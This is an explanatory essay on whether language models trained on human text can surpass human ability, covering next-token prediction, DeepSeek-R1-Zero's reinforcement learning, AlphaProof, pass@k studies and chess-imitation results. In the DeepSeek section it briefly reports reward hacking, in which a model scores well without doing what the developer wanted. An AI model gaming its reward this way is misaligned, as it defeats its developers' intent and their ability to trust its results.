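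Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, defended the same idea in a 2023 interview with Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". In his view, the statistics of people's words come from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor could work those out. He suggested that a model could go beyond the people in its data if asked what someone with far greater insight would do. Even if no such person existed, he thought, the model could extrapolate from ordinary people. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He also doubted that this exact method would be the final form of AGI.

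Predicting text can teach a model to do something it wasn't explicitly trained for, as OpenAI discovered by accident. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) describes how the researcher Alec Radford trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network also turned out to be one of the best systems available for judging whether a review was positive or negative. Angry and happy customers write different things, so information about the customer's mood made the next character easier to predict. Learning the cause of a disease this way would be much harder, because mood is visible throughout a review and Radford's network had millions of examples of it.

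Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist quoted in the same article, argued in 2023 that language models work on "fossilized" outputs of human language and cannot understand them because they lack models of the world. The metaphor is good, but it doesn't prove his point, because palaeontologists have learned a great deal about dinosaurs from fossils. They did, however, also have living animals to compare the fossils with.

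### What follows from a target with no human ceiling

Yudkowsky's examples show that the training target extends beyond human level, which answers the objection that a model trained on human writing must stop at human level because humans wrote the text. A model that had already matched the best human could still reduce its loss by predicting experimental results more accurately. One reviewer of the post on the forum LessWrong called the point valid despite expecting language models to be a dead end.

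Yudkowsky went further, calling it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Another LessWrong reviewer thought he had confused this with the claim that being human is not enough to predict all the text on the internet. Being human is also not enough to do everything that people try to do, and a more intelligent person would do those things better. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* defends language models by comparing next-token prediction to the brain's prediction of its next sensory input. If that comparison is right, people also learn from a task that could be done better than any human does it, yet they reach only human intelligence. How capable a learner becomes must then depend on other things, such as its design, its data and how much it can compute.

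An experiment on the training task supports this. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text. They were right 29 percent of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored close to the average. The gap was much smaller when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, so some of it may come from the unusual way models divide text. But GPT-3 was clearly ahead at predicting text when people were still better at answering questions and writing code, which shows that a model can be superhuman at its training task without being superhuman at the tasks people want it to do.

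*The pitfalls of next-token prediction (2024)* makes a similar point about planning, and adds that language models may have scored well in that experiment partly because they store more general knowledge than people do. The paper traces some planning failures to next-token training rather than to the transformer, the network design that most language models use. During this training, the model usually sees the correct preceding text at every step. If the writer planned ahead, that text may reveal what comes later, so the model can predict the next word correctly without making its own plan.

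Gradient descent (the step-by-step training procedure) also can't find everything that would reduce the loss. Yudkowsky gives the example of a list of passwords and their hashes, which are scrambled codes that are easy to compute from a password and very hard to reverse. A model that learned to reverse them would have a lower loss. But a good hash function gives no hint that a guess is nearly right, so training has no series of small improvements to follow. The model would learn what the list looks like but not how to reverse the hashes. Medicine is much easier to learn this way, because even a rough idea of liver disease improves a model's predictions, and a better idea improves them further. Most of the interesting cases, including new scientific theories, are probably somewhere between these two, and nobody knows how to predict where.

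Even a gradual improvement can be too small to matter much in training. In the liver example, knowing the patient's history saved 0.37 nats on one word. If the report is 500 tokens long, that is less than a thousandth of a nat per token, while grammar affects nearly every token. Gao's 2021 essay described this problem in a weak scenario, where models might use up their capacity on the names of every town on Earth, or on making typos exactly as people do, before they learned much about logic or physics. Developers would keep building larger models that were only slightly better, and eventually people would give up.

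The size of the corpus matters too. With unlimited new reports, the model could keep improving only by learning what the reports have in common. With a finite collection, it can also reduce its loss by memorising particular documents. According to The New Atlantis, models do this with text they see repeatedly. A model that remembers this patient's report will predict "normal" perfectly without knowing anything about ammonia. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever described pretraining data as something like "the whole world as projected by people onto text", but he also said that the data is clearly finite and that models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

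The If Anyone Builds It website argues that training on human text is not a fundamental barrier, because gradient descent strengthens whatever predicts well, whether or not a human ever thought of it. It adds that this doesn't show that language models in particular will learn enough to automate science and technology: "We don't know whether they can or can't." That conclusion is right, because the argument about prediction removes a reason for thinking that language models must fail but leaves open how far they will get.

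Gao wrote in 2020 that if a later model showed an "uncanny ability to predict outcomes in the real world", it would be a sign that his plan might work. Some people now claim to see this ability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that one startup founder said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. But founders have an obvious reason to publicize such results, and people whose systems lost money have much less reason to share theirs. AGI Friday, which is otherwise enthusiastic about recent models, gives no more than a 15 percent chance that AI forecasters will soon be wildly superhuman. Commercial language models since ChatGPT have also been trained with reinforcement learning, so even a proven record of successful forecasts wouldn't show how much of that ability came from learning to predict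 text.

### Records, opinions and mistakes

The ammonia example works because the next word records a measurement. Much internet text repeats what someone thinks or what someone else wrote, but the gradient $p - y$ has the same form in every case, because $y$ depends on which word is in the document, whether or not it is true. If the laboratory had mixed up the samples, the model would have received the same correction towards "normal".

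A single medical report can contain both text that depends on what the doctor believes and text that depends on what is wrong with the patient. Suppose a report says that the patient's confusion must be psychological because their ammonia was normal, but the real cause is an infection. To predict the diagnosis, the model needs to know how doctors think, including the mistakes they make. To predict the fever two days later, it needs to know about infections. So the best predictor would represent both the true cause and the doctor's mistake, and would use the mistake when predicting what the doctor writes. A base model might therefore contain the right answer and still give the wrong one, because the wrong one usually appears in that kind of document.

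If the report never mentions the fever, training doesn't reward the model for learning about the infection. Gao acknowledged a version of this problem, writing that for many physical phenomena, it is much easier to model what people think about them than the phenomena themselves. He thought developers could solve the problem by adding data that people had not produced, which would take the training beyond human text.

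Silver's flat-earthers are the extreme case, in which nearly everyone repeats the same mistake. Krestnikov (2026) tested something similar on a small scale in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong solutions his error-generating program could have produced. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent.

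When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer 59 percent of the time, and smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When all the errors for a type of problem followed a single false rule, no model from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer. Random mistakes are hard to predict because each one is different, while a consistent mistake is as easy to learn as the truth. In another of Krestnikov's experiments, however, the correct answers did beat a single false rule, with about 56 percent at 86 million parameters, and he has no full explanation for the difference.

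Krestnikov also shows that a test can exaggerate a model's preference for truth. Suppose half the answers in the training data are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50 percent and each error 5 percent. The correct answer is then more probable in every one-to-one comparison, even though the model has no preference for truth. In his 86-million-parameter models, such comparisons overstated the preference three- to fourfold.

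These models were tiny, and nothing else in their training text depended on which answer was right. In real text, other details usually depend on what is true. For example, a doctor with a false theory of a disease will recommend treatments that fail, and medical records will include some of those failures. The usual reply to the worry about unreliable text is that a model can use such connections to learn which sources are accurate.

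*Taken out of context* (2023) tested this idea by fine-tuning models (training them further on a small set of texts) on descriptions of invented chatbots. Some descriptions came from two named news sources that disagreed. Others had no named source, and these agreed with one of the two sources more often than with the other. In every condition, the models learned to give the answers of the source that agreed more often with the unsourced descriptions. So a model can learn which source is reliable without being told whom to trust. But because the models learned this from agreement with the unsourced descriptions, the same process would have taught them to trust the wrong source if those descriptions had repeated the false ones.

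The experiment also made the task easier than pretraining does, because each conflicting description came with the name of its source. *The SMeL Test (2025)*, a benchmark of media literacy in language models, notes that pretraining documents come in no particular order and without information about their source. Models must judge sources mainly by superficial features of style, which would make a well-written medical hoax hard to distinguish from a medical journal. Some researchers have trained small models on documents labelled with their web addresses, and the paper describes this approach as promising. Labels could help a model discount careless or dishonest sources, but they would not help it discount a mistake that careful sources share.

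## The case for combining pretraining with trial and error

Dwarkesh Patel replied to Sutton that a model should get its knowledge and its first attempts from text, then improve on them by trial and error. Most developers work from the same assumption. When a program checks the attempts, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Such a program can catch even a mistake that every careful source shares, but only on questions whose answers it can check.

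### Why a random start fails

AlphaZero could start with random moves because its opponent was just as weak. When two players choose Go moves at random, one of them still wins, so even the first game gives the program something to learn from. A language model trying to solve a fixed problem has no equally weak opponent to beat, so it can't count on early successes to learn from.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the verifier accepts one particular answer, five tokens long. Before any training, the model gives every token about the same probability, so its chance of writing that answer is

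$$\left(\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^5 \approx 3.2\times10^{-24}$$

Letting the answer appear anywhere in an output of 32,768 tokens raises the chance of success to about $10^{-19}$. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on about 5.3 million attempted answers. If all of them had been random text, the chance of even one success would have been about one in 2 trillion. Without a success, no attempt is better than any other, so the model has nothing to learn from.

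However, DeepSeek's model had already been trained on a great deal of text, and before reinforcement learning began it could answer 15.6 percent of the questions in a hard mathematics competition. At that rate, 16 attempts would produce two or three correct answers on average.

This calculation is about hard problems with a reward only for the final answer. It doesn't rule out Silver's plan to start from nothing in a simulated world, where a designer could begin with much easier tasks and fewer possible actions.

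### From a correct answer to a changed network

DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. The verifier gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result is the answer's advantage:

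$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The size of the correction depends on how surprising the result was:

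| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, therefore has no effect.

The update is close to the one in the ammonia example, where the gradient on each token's score was $p - y$, with $y = 1$ for the word in the document. Here the gradient is $A(p - y)$, with $y = 1$ for the token the model wrote. If a token had a probability of 0.2 and appears in a correct answer, the gradient on its score is $1.73 \times (0.2 - 1) = -1.39$, so training raises the score. In a wrong answer the gradient is $+0.46$, so training lowers it. The same mathematics that makes a human writer's words more likely therefore also makes the model's own correct answers more likely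 and its wrong answers less likely.

Two safeguards limit how far training can change the model. One stops rewarding further changes once an answer's probability is too far from what it was when the model wrote it. The other penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

Since the reward applies to the whole answer, every token gets the same advantage, including those in irrelevant remarks and harmless mistakes. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Nishil Patel and Saxe (2026) explain why comparing answers to the same question partly solves this problem. Suppose that, in the group of eight, a useful step appears in both correct answers and in one wrong one. Its advantages add up to $2 \times 1.73 - 0.58 = 2.89$, so it becomes more likely. A verbal habit that appears in one correct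 answer and three wrong ones has a total of zero. A bad shortcut that happens to lead to one correct answer and five wrong ones has a total of −1.15, so it becomes less likely. A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, discards the wrong answers and trains on the correct ones as if they were ordinary text, so the model would learn the shortcut.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, skipping the usual stage of training on worked solutions. It hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model tried. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and received a reward for correct ones. A program checked correctness by comparing final answers to mathematics problems with the known results and by running code against test cases. The model received a second reward, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning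 and the answer in the right places.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also published in *Nature*, reports R1-Zero's results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The model's accuracy rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps, or from about 5 of the 30 questions to about 23. It reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts at each question. Both final scores are well above the human competitors' average.

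The model's answers also became much longer. It increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although DeepSeek didn't specifically reward either, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers, since accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

The "Zero" in R1-Zero echoes AlphaGo Zero, but it can refer only to the absence of worked solutions, because R1-Zero started with everything its base model had learned from text. The experiment does show that a model can learn to reason much better without anyone demonstrating how, which is a point in favour of Silver and Sutton.

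R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of conversational examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but the results slightly worse.

DeepSeek had no program to check whether answers were helpful, so it trained a second network to predict which answers people would prefer. It used this reward only in the last 400 steps of training, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted. It did not use such networks for reasoning tasks. Trial and error is much less reliable when the reward comes from a prediction of what people prefer.

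### AlphaProof

AlphaProof's network began by predicting the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, although Silver often cites the system as an example of learning from experience. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the system, which writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. After pretraining, the network learned to imitate human proofs from about 300,000 examples, each pairing the state of a proof with the step a person took next.

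The main stage of training resembles AlphaZero. The network takes an unfinished proof, suggests steps and predicts how many more the proof will need. A tree search tries the suggestions in Lean, which returns the new state of the proof. If a step splits a theorem into several parts, the search has to prove all of them. The system loses one point for each step, so it learns to find short proofs.

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position that leads to every problem, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems. People had written very few in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. One problem could have many different translations, and some were wrong, but the system could still try to prove or disprove the wrong ones. Human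 text therefore supplied most of AlphaProof's training problems as well as its starting point.

For a very hard problem, AlphaProof can also train at test time. It generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and practises on those until it can solve the original. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, more computing gave steady gains:

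| Computing per problem | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Search, 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

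AlphaProof had more help than the contestants. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each solution took two to three days of test-time training. Some questions asked for an answer and a proof, so the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Still, its success rate on unseen problems kept rising throughout reinforcement learning, so imitating human proofs can't explain the whole result. The result also contradicts Sutton's claim that adding experience to a system that starts from human data has always turned out badly in practice, although he could reply that a system that starts without human data might eventually do better.

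The main reinforcement learning stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Test-time training at the highest setting would use the same amount of compute in total on 160 problems. For R1-Zero, the length limits imply that the model generated at most about 210 billion tokens during reinforcement learning, and probably far fewer. These figures don't show what share of the total computing budget went to reinforcement learning. That share would also be a poor measure of where a model's abilities come from, because a short stage of training can depend on everything learned before it.

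### What replaces the random start and the rules

Both systems start with a network trained on human text instead of AlphaZero's randomly initialized one, and they use a checker instead of the rules of the game.

| | AlphaZero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AlphaProof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Random network | Base model trained on text | Network trained on text, then on human proofs |
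| Tasks | One starting position per game | A fixed set of questions | About 80 million translated problems |
| Source of better attempts | Tree search | Comparison of 16 answers | Tree search |
| Check | Rules of the game | Known answers and code tests | Lean |

Like the rules of a game, Lean shows what follows from each step and checks the final result. R1-Zero was trained with a list of correct answers, which can check only the final result, so it got no feedback on correctness until it had produced a whole solution.

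R1-Zero also lacks an opponent that improves along with it. As a model gets better at a fixed set of questions, more and more groups contain only correct answers, and it learns nothing from them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). Questions it answered correctly at least seven times out of eight rose from 16 percent of the training at the start to 64 percent at the end. Some researchers try to solve this by having systems write their own problems.

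### New ability or more reliable ability?

AlphaGo Zero clearly gained abilities that its initial random network didn't have. Letting that network play Lee Sedol 256 times and keeping the best game would not have produced a win. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them do reliably what they could already do occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$.

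Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves one 90 percent of the time and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 2 percent to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model had a 99 percent chance of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. For example, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with DeepSeek's method and tested it on new problems from the same collection:

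| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After training by trial and error, it solved 19, all among those 23. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Training on solutions from a stronger model raised that limit.

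With enough attempts, a model could guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, they found at least one valid solution from the base model. They acknowledge that random tokens would also succeed eventually, but reply that the base models needed only hundreds or thousands of attempts. That is a fair reply, because the untrained model above had such a small chance of success.

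Their explanation is that pretraining on human text makes success possible in a vast space of possible texts, but also limits what the model explores. Nearly everything it tries resembles what it already knew, and answers that differ greatly are usually nonsense and get no reward.

Some later results support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined a small model that, after reinforcement learning, solved 29 school mathematics problems the base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. But the paper also finds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

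The best-known evidence on the other side is ProRL, a 2025 project that trained models for much longer. As Abdulsalam and colleagues summarise the claim, this training made some problems solvable that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. The gains were on tasks where the base model did badly, and *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) singles out puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports experiments on families of artificial problems that need unfamiliar strategies, in which training in stages brought a model to a perfect score on one family.

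Chen and colleagues argue that the falling pass@256 scores are misleading. Developers typically sample about eight answers per problem during training. If one of the eight is correct, the model's success rate on that problem is probably near 12.5 percent, so 256 attempts would almost certainly solve it. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it solves fewer other problems. They tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row and found that some did become solvable. The model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so its overall score still fell.

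They then trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, using a penalty for wrong answers so that these groups still affected training. On difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's score. This rise is better evidence than the tracking, because 256 failures do not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing all 256. But the full method gains at most 0.4 percentage points on three of its four tests. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME, it gains 10 points, which is only three questions.

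Abdulsalam and colleagues have the clearest demonstration, because they controlled everything their first model had seen. They trained it from scratch on a puzzle in which rules replace groups of letters with single letters, showing it only one rule at a time. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter. Its output length was limited, so it could not finish the hardest strings by applying one rule at a time. The reward depended on the final letter and the format of the steps.

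During reinforcement learning, the model began to merge rules. For example, from the rules that "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it learned to turn "bae" into "a" in one move. Before this training, the model had solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Afterwards, it could reliably solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. A pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters showed a similar change when simplifying logic circuits. These shortcuts were new to the models, but all of them combined steps learned in pretraining.

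The two sides may be describing the same process at different scales. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves simple skills until the model can chain them into solutions it could not reach before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 percent of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and has less than a 1 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95 percent, the model will solve the problem on 36 percent of attempts. Yue's test would count this as a new ability, even though training only made each step more reliable.

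Studies of the networks' internals have not settled the matter. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. Its internal signals of arithmetic errors stayed equally easy to detect throughout, and they take this as evidence that its reasoning had not changed. But its accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, which leaves little improvement to explain, and a model could learn a new strategy without changing how it represents errors. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in reinforcement learning and present by the end.

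Greater reliability would be valuable even if Yue and colleagues were entirely right. Pass@k measures what a model can do when a perfect checker picks out its correct answers, and most users don't have such a checker. Someone who asks a model for a medical calculation isn't helped by 256 answers if only one is correct and they can't tell which.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that calls the dispute unresolved, cites a proof of a firmer limit, that these methods cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. Because the softmax gives every token some probability, a correct answer is always possible, and the practical limit is how many attempts a developer can run. A developer can train on a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, but not on one it solves once in $10^{19}$. For problems in between, Yue and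 colleagues suggest better ways of exploring, and letting a model act and revise over many turns instead of submitting one answer at a time.

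## Can a model trained on human data do better than the humans?

Two commenters on LessWrong argued about whether a transformer trained only on every recorded game of Go from before 2014, when the strongest players were still human, could ever play like AlphaZero. The sceptic thought the model would predict human moves, because that is what its training rewards. It might become slightly better than the best human, but nothing in the training would push it much further.

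The other commenter thought a trained model stores everything it has learned to recognise, rather than imitating one player. Each professional knows some things about Go, and to predict all of them well, a model has to learn what each of them knows. A little further training could then teach it to use all of that knowledge at once. They allowed that there might be too few real games for this, but expected that with many more games at the same human level, a little tuning could make the model superhuman at Go.

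The two were using different standards. AlphaZero is much stronger than the best human, so a model could be superhuman and still lose every game to it.

### Predicting professional moves and winning games

For their AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. It chose the same move as the human in 60.4 percent of test positions, which was better than any earlier network. It also predicted professional moves better than the network that learned by self-play. But the self-play program was a much stronger player, and it overtook the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

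Predicting experts more accurately does not necessarily lead to better play. A network that predicts professionals perfectly must also predict their mistakes. Learning from results instead allows a network to choose moves that no professional would consider. Go is also an unusually hard case for learning by prediction. Apart from the result, a Go record contains only moves that people chose, whereas a hospital report contains blood tests as well as a doctor's opinions. A model's next-token predictions can keep improving beyond human level, but on Go records they improve mainly because the model learns human habits.

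The experiment doesn't refute the claim about tuning, because Silver and colleagues didn't train the network any further after it learned from human games. AlphaGo Master is a closer test, because it learned from human games and then from self-play. It became superhuman, but its further training was full reinforcement learning, which takes much more computation than light tuning, and it still lost to AlphaGo Zero.

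*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program that learned Go from self-play, without human games or tree search during training. After five months on seven graphics processors, it played at about the level of the original AlphaGo. This suggests that the human-trained network mainly lacked the results of its own games.

### Learning chess from weak players

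A model can sometimes play better than the people it learned from without playing any games in training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers with 50 million parameters on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained three models on games between players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The models learned to predict the next character of each record, without being given the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. When a model played, it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

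The results depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choices. If the model gives move $i$ a probability $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ it plays that move with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. The model with a cap of 1,500 did not exceed it.

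Zhang and colleagues also prove that low temperature is necessary in the simplest case. Suppose $k$ players contribute equally to the data on every position. A perfect imitator's move probabilities are then the average of theirs, and so is its expected score:

$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \le \max_i R_i$$

An average can't be higher than the best score in it, so at a temperature of 1 the imitator can't beat its best teacher. A low temperature turns the average into a vote. Take three players and four positions, where each position has one best move and one tempting mistake:

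| Position | Anna | Ben | Carla | Model's probability for the best move | Model's most probable move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mistake | Best | Best | 2/3 | Best |
| 2 | Best | Mistake | Best | 2/3 | Best |
| 3 | Best | Best | Mistake | 2/3 | Best |
| 4 | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake | 0 | Mistake |

Each player finds the best move in two positions out of four. At a temperature of 1, the model also finds it half the time on average. At 0.5, its chance in each of the first three positions rises from 67 to 80 percent, which brings its average to 60 percent. Near zero, it gets three positions right, more than any of the players. No temperature helps in position 4, where all three players make the same mistake. If Carla alone had found the best move there, a low temperature would have made the model worse in that position, because it would have favored the mistake that Anna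 and Ben both made.

The chess models fit this account. For the model with a cap of 1,000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and different players blunder in different positions.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because its teachers' moves were too similar. A player rated 1,000 may play like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the difference between a 1,500 player and a 2,000 player. They found less variety in the stronger group's moves, although they could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. A 1,500 rating is still amateur level, and the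 improved 1,000-cap model was weaker than the lowest level of Stockfish they tested.

If stronger players have more of their mistakes in common, a model trained on professional Go records is less likely to show this effect. A vote among professionals could not have picked AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's ability to remove human errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

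### Four ways past the human level

Removing errors is only one way for a model to do better than the people it learned from. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, described several others, and Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, later tested three mechanisms in experiments. Including discovery, which those experiments left out, there are four:

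| Way past the human level | What it requires | Can prediction alone supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing errors | People make different mistakes | Yes, with low-temperature sampling |
| Pooling many people's knowledge | People write mostly about what they know | Yes |
| Inferring what no writer inferred | The data contains the pieces, and the model can combine them | Partly |
| Discovering what the data does not imply | New observations | No |

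Abreu and colleagues invented a world of fictional people and places, so that no model could already have been trained on the facts. They simulated writers who were each right about some of the facts and wrong about the rest, and trained models on their text. When 100 writers were each right about only 20 percent of the facts, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, answered more than 80 percent correctly. About 20 writers gave the correct answer for each fact, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

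Real people often share misconceptions, so a majority vote may give the wrong answer. A model trained on their combined text can still do better than each of them if the people who know about a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 percent of legal questions and 30 percent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer has the opposite scores. Each is right 60 percent of the time overall. If each writes 90 percent of the text about their own field, a model that imitates the mixture is right $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.3=84$ percent of the time, even at a temperature of 1. If each writes half the text about both fields, the model is right 60 percent of the time, the same as they are.

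For two writers $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model sampling in this way can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\big]>0$$

where $r$ is how well a writer does on a question and $g$ is the share of the text on that question that the writer contributes. In their experiment, writers who each knew as little as 1 percent of the facts could produce a model with nearly perfect accuracy, provided there were enough of them and they mostly kept to what they knew. The condition can fail in practice. Cunningham points out that a model will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer, because astrologers write most of the text about it.

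Pooling also helps to explain how a model can outperform a single teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses a puzzle in which a model with 60 percent accuracy learns from a teacher with 70 percent accuracy and reaches 75 percent. This is possible if the two answer partly different sets of questions correctly. If both are right on the same 45 questions out of 100, at least one of them is right on 85, so the student can learn from the teacher and still keep some of its own correct answers to questions the teacher gets wrong.

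How impressive this is depends on whom the model is compared with. Cunningham distinguishes between beating the best single person across all questions and beating the best person on each question. The lawyer-cryptographer model beats both people overall, but it would lose to the lawyer on law and to the cryptographer on cryptography. That model would be extremely useful to someone who needs help with many subjects, but a model has to meet the second, harder standard to advance a field beyond its experts. The defender of the Go model on LessWrong hoped for a version of this, in which the model combines one player's knowledge of openings with another's knowledge of endgames in a single game.

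### Putting the pieces together

Prediction has a more mixed record when no writer has the answer. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that join two facts. One writer might know that Mira's teacher is Tomas, and another that Tomas was born in Velin, while nobody knows where Mira's teacher was born. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the single facts and on up to 80,000 examples of joined facts that one writer did know. The model then correctly answered 34 percent of the questions that no writer could answer. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common birthplace, would have scored 20 percent.

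The model knew the individual facts almost perfectly, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them. When Abreu and colleagues let it write down the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60 percent. It could then look up two facts one after the other instead of combining them in a single prediction. More examples of combined facts also helped, but individual writers can supply only the combinations they have already worked out.

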